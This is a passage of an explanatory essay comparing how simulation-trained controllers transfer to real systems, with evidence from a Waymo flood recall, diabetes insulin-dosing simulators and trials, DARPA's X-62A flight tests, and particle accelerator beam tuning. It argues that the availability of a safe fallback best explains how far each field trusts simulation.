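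When a company discovers a dangerous condition, it can also keep its vehicles away from it. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected water on a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo began an interim remedy the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. In the weighted sum, this reduces the share of service that involves floods but leaves the failure rate in a flood unchanged. The remedy took effect much faster than new software could have, but weather forecasts can't predict flooding from a burst water main.

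## Evidence from medicine, flight and particle accelerators

Roads are hard to simulate partly because almost anything can appear on them. Blood sugar regulation, aircraft motion and particle beams involve far less of this variety. If variety were the only problem, safety results from simulation should hold up much better in medicine, flight and accelerator physics, where engineers also train controllers in simulation and then run them on the real system.

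### Virtual patients in place of animals

People with type 1 diabetes make no insulin, the hormone that moves sugar (glucose) out of the blood. An artificial pancreas is a closed loop in which a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a program chooses an insulin dose and a pump delivers it. Too little insulin damages blood vessels over the years, but too much is immediately dangerous because the brain depends on glucose and stores only a few minutes' supply. Doctors consider a glucose level below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) low.

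In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova in place of animal trials for certain insulin treatments, including automated dosing. *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014) describes its equations, which track glucose from the stomach through the gut and blood into the tissues, and insulin from under the skin to the blood and liver. The simulator has 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children), each with different constants in those equations. It also simulates the errors of glucose sensors and pumps, according to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*. Simulating a day takes less than two seconds.

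The equations include a sensor delay, which many driving simulators leave out. The sensor sits in the fluid under the skin, where the glucose level $G_s$ follows the blood level $G$ with a lag:

$$\frac{dG_s}{dt}=\frac{G-G_s}{T_s}.$$

If $T_s$ is 10 minutes and blood glucose falls steadily by 2 mg/dL a minute, the reading settles 20 mg/dL above the true value. A patient whose sensor shows 85 mg/dL then has a true value of 65 mg/dL.

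The FDA accepted the simulator for a limited purpose. According to slides by Kovatchev (2019), one of its developers, it may stand in for the body's use of glucose and insulin, the performance of the sensor, and the delivery of insulin under the skin. Dalla Man and colleagues write that acceptance of both the 2008 version and its 2013 successor covered only a single meal. Human trials remained necessary. *Diabetes Technology*, a review of the field, explains that a dosing program may do well in simulation but badly in patients, so simulation serves mainly to test extreme situations and discard poor designs.

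### Twice as many lows in real patients

The developers fitted the original model to 204 healthy people and then adjusted its averages to represent diabetes. *The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* (2014) reports that in later human trials of automated dosing, real patients had low glucose much more often than the virtual ones.

*In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments* (Visentin, 2016) reports 96 glucose curves from 24 patients, who each ate dinner and breakfast on two occasions. For each curve, the researchers gave the same meal and insulin to 100 virtual adults and picked the one whose glucose followed the real curve most closely.

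| Over 96 meals | Real patients | 2008 simulator | 2013 simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average glucose | 156.9 mg/dL | 155.9 mg/dL | 157.3 mg/dL |
| Episodes of high glucose | 72 | 61 | 67 |
| Episodes of low glucose | 37 | 19 | 32 |
| Share of time with low glucose | 4.0% | 2.5% | 6.2% |

Judged by average glucose, the 2008 version was almost perfect, yet it missed about half of the dangerous episodes. Stocco and colleagues' small car showed the same pattern. Here the cause was a gap in the physiology. When glucose falls below a certain level, insulin unexpectedly becomes more effective at removing it, which pushes the level down further. The 2013 version added this effect to the rate at which tissues take up glucose:

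$$U=\frac{\big[V_{m0}+V_{mx}X(1+r_1\cdot\text{risk})\big]\,G_t}{K_{m0}+G_t}.$$

$X$ is the action of insulin, $G_t$ is the glucose in the tissues, and the other symbols except "risk" are constants for each virtual patient. The "risk" term, which the 2008 version did not have, is zero at normal glucose, rises as glucose falls, and stops rising at 60 mg/dL.

The update brought the number of low-glucose episodes close to the number in real patients, but the virtual patients then spent about 50% more time with low glucose. Overestimating this time leads to false alarms rather than false confidence in a controller's safety.

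The comparison was also lenient. Picking the best of 100 virtual patients after seeing the real curve shows that the simulator can reproduce that curve, not that it would have predicted it. In a stricter version, the researchers considered only virtual patients who needed a similar amount of insulin for a given meal. They still found a match for all but eight curves, all of which included low glucose. The test was also open-loop, because the virtual patients received the recorded doses.

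People respond differently to insulin at different times of day, but in the 2008 and 2013 versions of the simulator, a given meal produced the same glucose curve in a virtual patient at any hour, as *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* points out. No single virtual patient could therefore match a real person's response to both breakfast and dinner. A 2017 version added daily variation. According to *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients*, the simulator also omits exercise.

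### Learned dosing controllers

The learned dosing controllers that have reached patients are mostly copies of older programs. At the University of Virginia, researchers ran an established insulin-dosing program through about 4.5 million simulated days and trained a neural network to imitate it. Fifteen adults then used both versions for 20 hours each in a hotel, according to UVA Health's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds*. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, report that glucose stayed in the target range 86.08% of the time with the network and 87.25% with the original, and was too low 1.88% and 1.79% of the time, respectively.

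Nobody had an adverse event, but the network had controlled dosing for only 12.5 days in total, and zero events in 15 people is compatible with a true rate of up to 18% per session. Stronger evidence comes from running the network and the program it copies at the same time on the same readings, a form of shadow running. Their doses differed by an average of 0.031 units an hour, less than 2% of what the simulator's average adult needs. The network's safety case can therefore rest largely on the original program's record. The network's advantage is speed. It computes a dose in 1.4 milliseconds instead of 8.3 and could run on the small processor in a pump.

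In a second trial, six adults used a network called AIDANET for a week in their daily lives rather than in a hotel, with remote safety monitoring. In 99% of cases, its small automatic doses were within 0.032 units of what the original program would have given, and the two doses never differed when glucose was below 70.

Controllers that learn their dosing strategy by trial and error are further from clinical use. *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* (Zhao, Chaw and colleagues, 2025) lists safety and slow training among the obstacles. One human trial adds a module trained this way to AIDANET. Participants use AIDANET without the module at home for a week, then stay in a hotel, according to Veeva's *safety and feasibility of a machine learning bolus priming*. Tundra Space's *Safety and Feasibility of a Machine-Learning Bolus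 Priming* lists 16 participants and a completion date of July 2025. The trial is not among the seven that Rodrigues and colleagues found in searches up to July 2026.

Another team trained a complete dosing controller in simulation and then tested it on pigs. Its paper, *Zero-shot automated insulin delivery for type 1 diabetes*, reports good control when the controller was not told about meals, but says that human trials are needed before any claim of clinical benefit. The FDA allows developers to skip this kind of animal test, but running it seems prudent because the FDA accepted the earlier simulators only for a single-meal scenario, and this controller had to handle unannounced meals spread over a day.

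Automated dosing systems in general are also still normally tested in large human trials. In 2026 the pump maker Insulet began a trial of up to 350 adults with type 2 diabetes to test a system that needs no information about meals, according to Close Concerns' *Insulet initiates EVOLVE pivotal trial for fully closed-loop AID in T2D*.

### New software between flights

The X-62A is an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force modified so experimental software can fly it. In December 2022, teams working for DARPA, the US military's research agency, loaded learned controllers into it and made several flights over a few days. Less than three years earlier, the programme's software had flown only simulated dogfights, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

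Practice took place in simulation because a controller that learns by trial and error has to lose many dogfights, which no air force would allow in a real jet. Flight testing was still needed. An official from a related Air Force programme, quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory, called it critical to fly the controllers "to validate the difference from the simulator to live flights". The official did not describe that difference, so the X-62A is better evidence of how to manage a reality gap than of how large the gap is.

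The teams changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the aircraft flies. This gives some idea of how much they learned in the air, although some of the changes were presumably planned additions rather than corrections. The changes also make the flights weaker evidence of reliability. Twenty-one successful flights with one version would support a failure rate below about 13% per flight, but these flights were spread over many versions, so they don't establish even that for the last one.

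The teams could work this way because safety depended on safety pilots and a safety trip, not on the learned controller. The pilots were on board and could take over. The safety trip disconnects the experimental software when the flight exceeds preset limits, much as a runtime monitor hands control to a backup. According to the Research Laboratory's official, this protection let a team fly a controller, update it using the flight data and fly the new version within hours, without airworthiness problems.

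The testers also made the flights harder in stages, starting with defensive manoeuvres and moving on to nose-to-nose attacks in which the X-62A and a crewed F-16 came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds from meeting. A pilot who took over only then would have had almost no time to turn away, so the limits had to take effect earlier.

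Later flights, in a campaign called HAVE HEAT, gave a learned controller real-time targeting information from an infrared sensor on the aircraft. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed* reports that the aircraft carried out 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights. Even if every intercept went as planned, the true failure rate could be as high as 10%. Another project tested missile evasion. BoltFlight's *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests* reports that trainee test pilots helped to define the threats, so these tests, like the road scenarios, depended on what people thought to include.

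### Model error and drift in particle accelerators

Operators of particle accelerators spend much of their time adjusting the magnets that steer and focus the beam. In *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*, Anzalone (2026) divides the gap between a simulated accelerator and a real one into model error and slow drift of the machine.

Suppose a simulator puts the beam 0.2 millimetres to the left of where the real magnets send it. This model error is present from the first day, and a single set of paired tests will reveal it. Now suppose the simulator is exactly right on Monday, but temperature changes move the real beam by 0.02 millimetres a day. After ten days, this drift also produces a gap of 0.2 millimetres, although Monday's tests found nothing. A better simulator fixes the model error, but handling drift requires repeated measurement or a controller that keeps correcting itself.

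The diabetes simulator had both kinds of problem. It left out the effect of insulin at low glucose, which was a model error. A patient's response also changes between dinner and breakfast, which resembles drift but happens within hours.

Researchers trained a network to adjust the magnets at ARES, a research accelerator in Hamburg, until the beam had the right position and size. They trained it in simulation because the network needed six million interactions, and each one takes 10 to 20 seconds on the real accelerator. Training on the machine would have taken about three years of continuous beam time, according to *Cheetah* (2024), which presents the simulator.

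*Learning to Do or Learning While Doing* (2023) reports that its first accelerator-control networks did well in simulation but "failed altogether in the real world". The researchers went back to training, then ran the final network on the accelerator in 22 of the 300 cases they had simulated. It gave a better beam in fewer steps than Bayesian optimisation, both in simulation and on the accelerator.

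However, the simulator predicted the results of Bayesian optimisation better than those of the network. Bayesian optimisation performed almost identically in both settings, while the network did somewhat worse on the real machine. This is probably because the optimiser learns only from the machine it is tuning, whereas the network retains what it learned in simulation, including the simulator's errors. Both methods had fewer steps on the machine than in simulation, and the network had the fewest, which may explain part of its decline. Still, a team that had validated the simulator using only the optimiser would have overestimated the simulator's accuracy for the learned controller.

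Engineers can design a learned controller to depend less on the simulator's exact values. At the European laboratory CERN, researchers used simulated data to train controllers for the Proton Synchrotron, a ring that prepares beams for the Large Hadron Collider. The controllers learn how to change the settings given the current state of the beam. *Reinforcement Learning applied to Optimization of LHC beams* (2026) argues that such a strategy may still work on the real machine when the absolute values differ. Similarly, a thermostat can work without an exact figure for the heater's power. This approach helps with a constant offset and with slow drift, but not if the real beam moves in the opposite direction from the simulated one.

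Some accelerators produce training data faster than a simulation can. In *Microsecond-Latency Feedback at a Particle Accelerator by Online Reinforcement Learning on Hardware* (2024), a controller collected its training data from the real machine in 76 milliseconds. A deliberately lightweight simulation took 17.6 seconds to produce the same amount, about 230 times as long. Training on the real machine means that the training and operating environments match at first, although they can still drift apart later. However, every mistake made during training happens on real equipment.

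### Why some fields trust simulation further

In all three fields, teams went from simulation to the real system after very different amounts of intermediate testing.

| | Insulin dosing | X-62A | Beam tuning at ARES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical model | Detailed, but patients vary from person to person and hour to hour | Well-studied aircraft | Simple and fast |
| Time between decisions | Minutes | Fractions of a second | 10–20 seconds |
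| Fallback | Stop the pump or eat sugar, but injected insulin keeps working | Safety trip and pilots | Restore earlier magnet settings |
| Real trials of learned controllers | 15 adults for 20 hours, 6 for a week | 21 flights in the first year | 22 runs |
| What simulation replaced | Animal trials | Practice dogfights | About three years of beam time |

The number of real trials explains little because it is small in every case. Loop speed affects how much a team needs simulation, as the two accelerator experiments show, but not how much the team trusts the results. A team with a slow machine has to train in simulation even if the simulator is poor.

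The quality of the physical model explains more. Physical models are weakest in medicine, where developers move most cautiously. But model quality cannot explain why the ARES team could deploy its network directly on the accelerator after training in a simple simulator, while the X-62A needed safety pilots despite decades of data on how an F-16 flies.

The availability of a safe fallback is the explanation that best fits all three cases. When the first ARES networks failed, the researchers lost some beam time and trained new ones. A failure in the X-62A could kill people, but the safety trip and the pilots made failures survivable, so new software could fly within hours. Insulin has the weakest fallback, because nobody can remove a dose once it is injected and a sleeping patient may not notice the need for sugar. Dosing controllers therefore went through more stages, with simulation, sometimes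 animal testing, and a supervised hotel stay before use in daily life.

A fallback makes it safer to act on a conclusion drawn from simulation, but it does not make the conclusion more accurate. The ARES team moved quickly even though its simulator had already given misleading results. Three fields are also too few to separate the effect of a fallback from that of the law, since medical regulators would require human trials of a dosing program even if every insulin pump came with an antidote. And the fallback has to suit the particular use. The safety trip that protects an X-62A at altitude would help much less close to the ground, and in an accelerator whose beam is powerful enough to damage its own equipment, a bad setting could do more than waste a few seconds.
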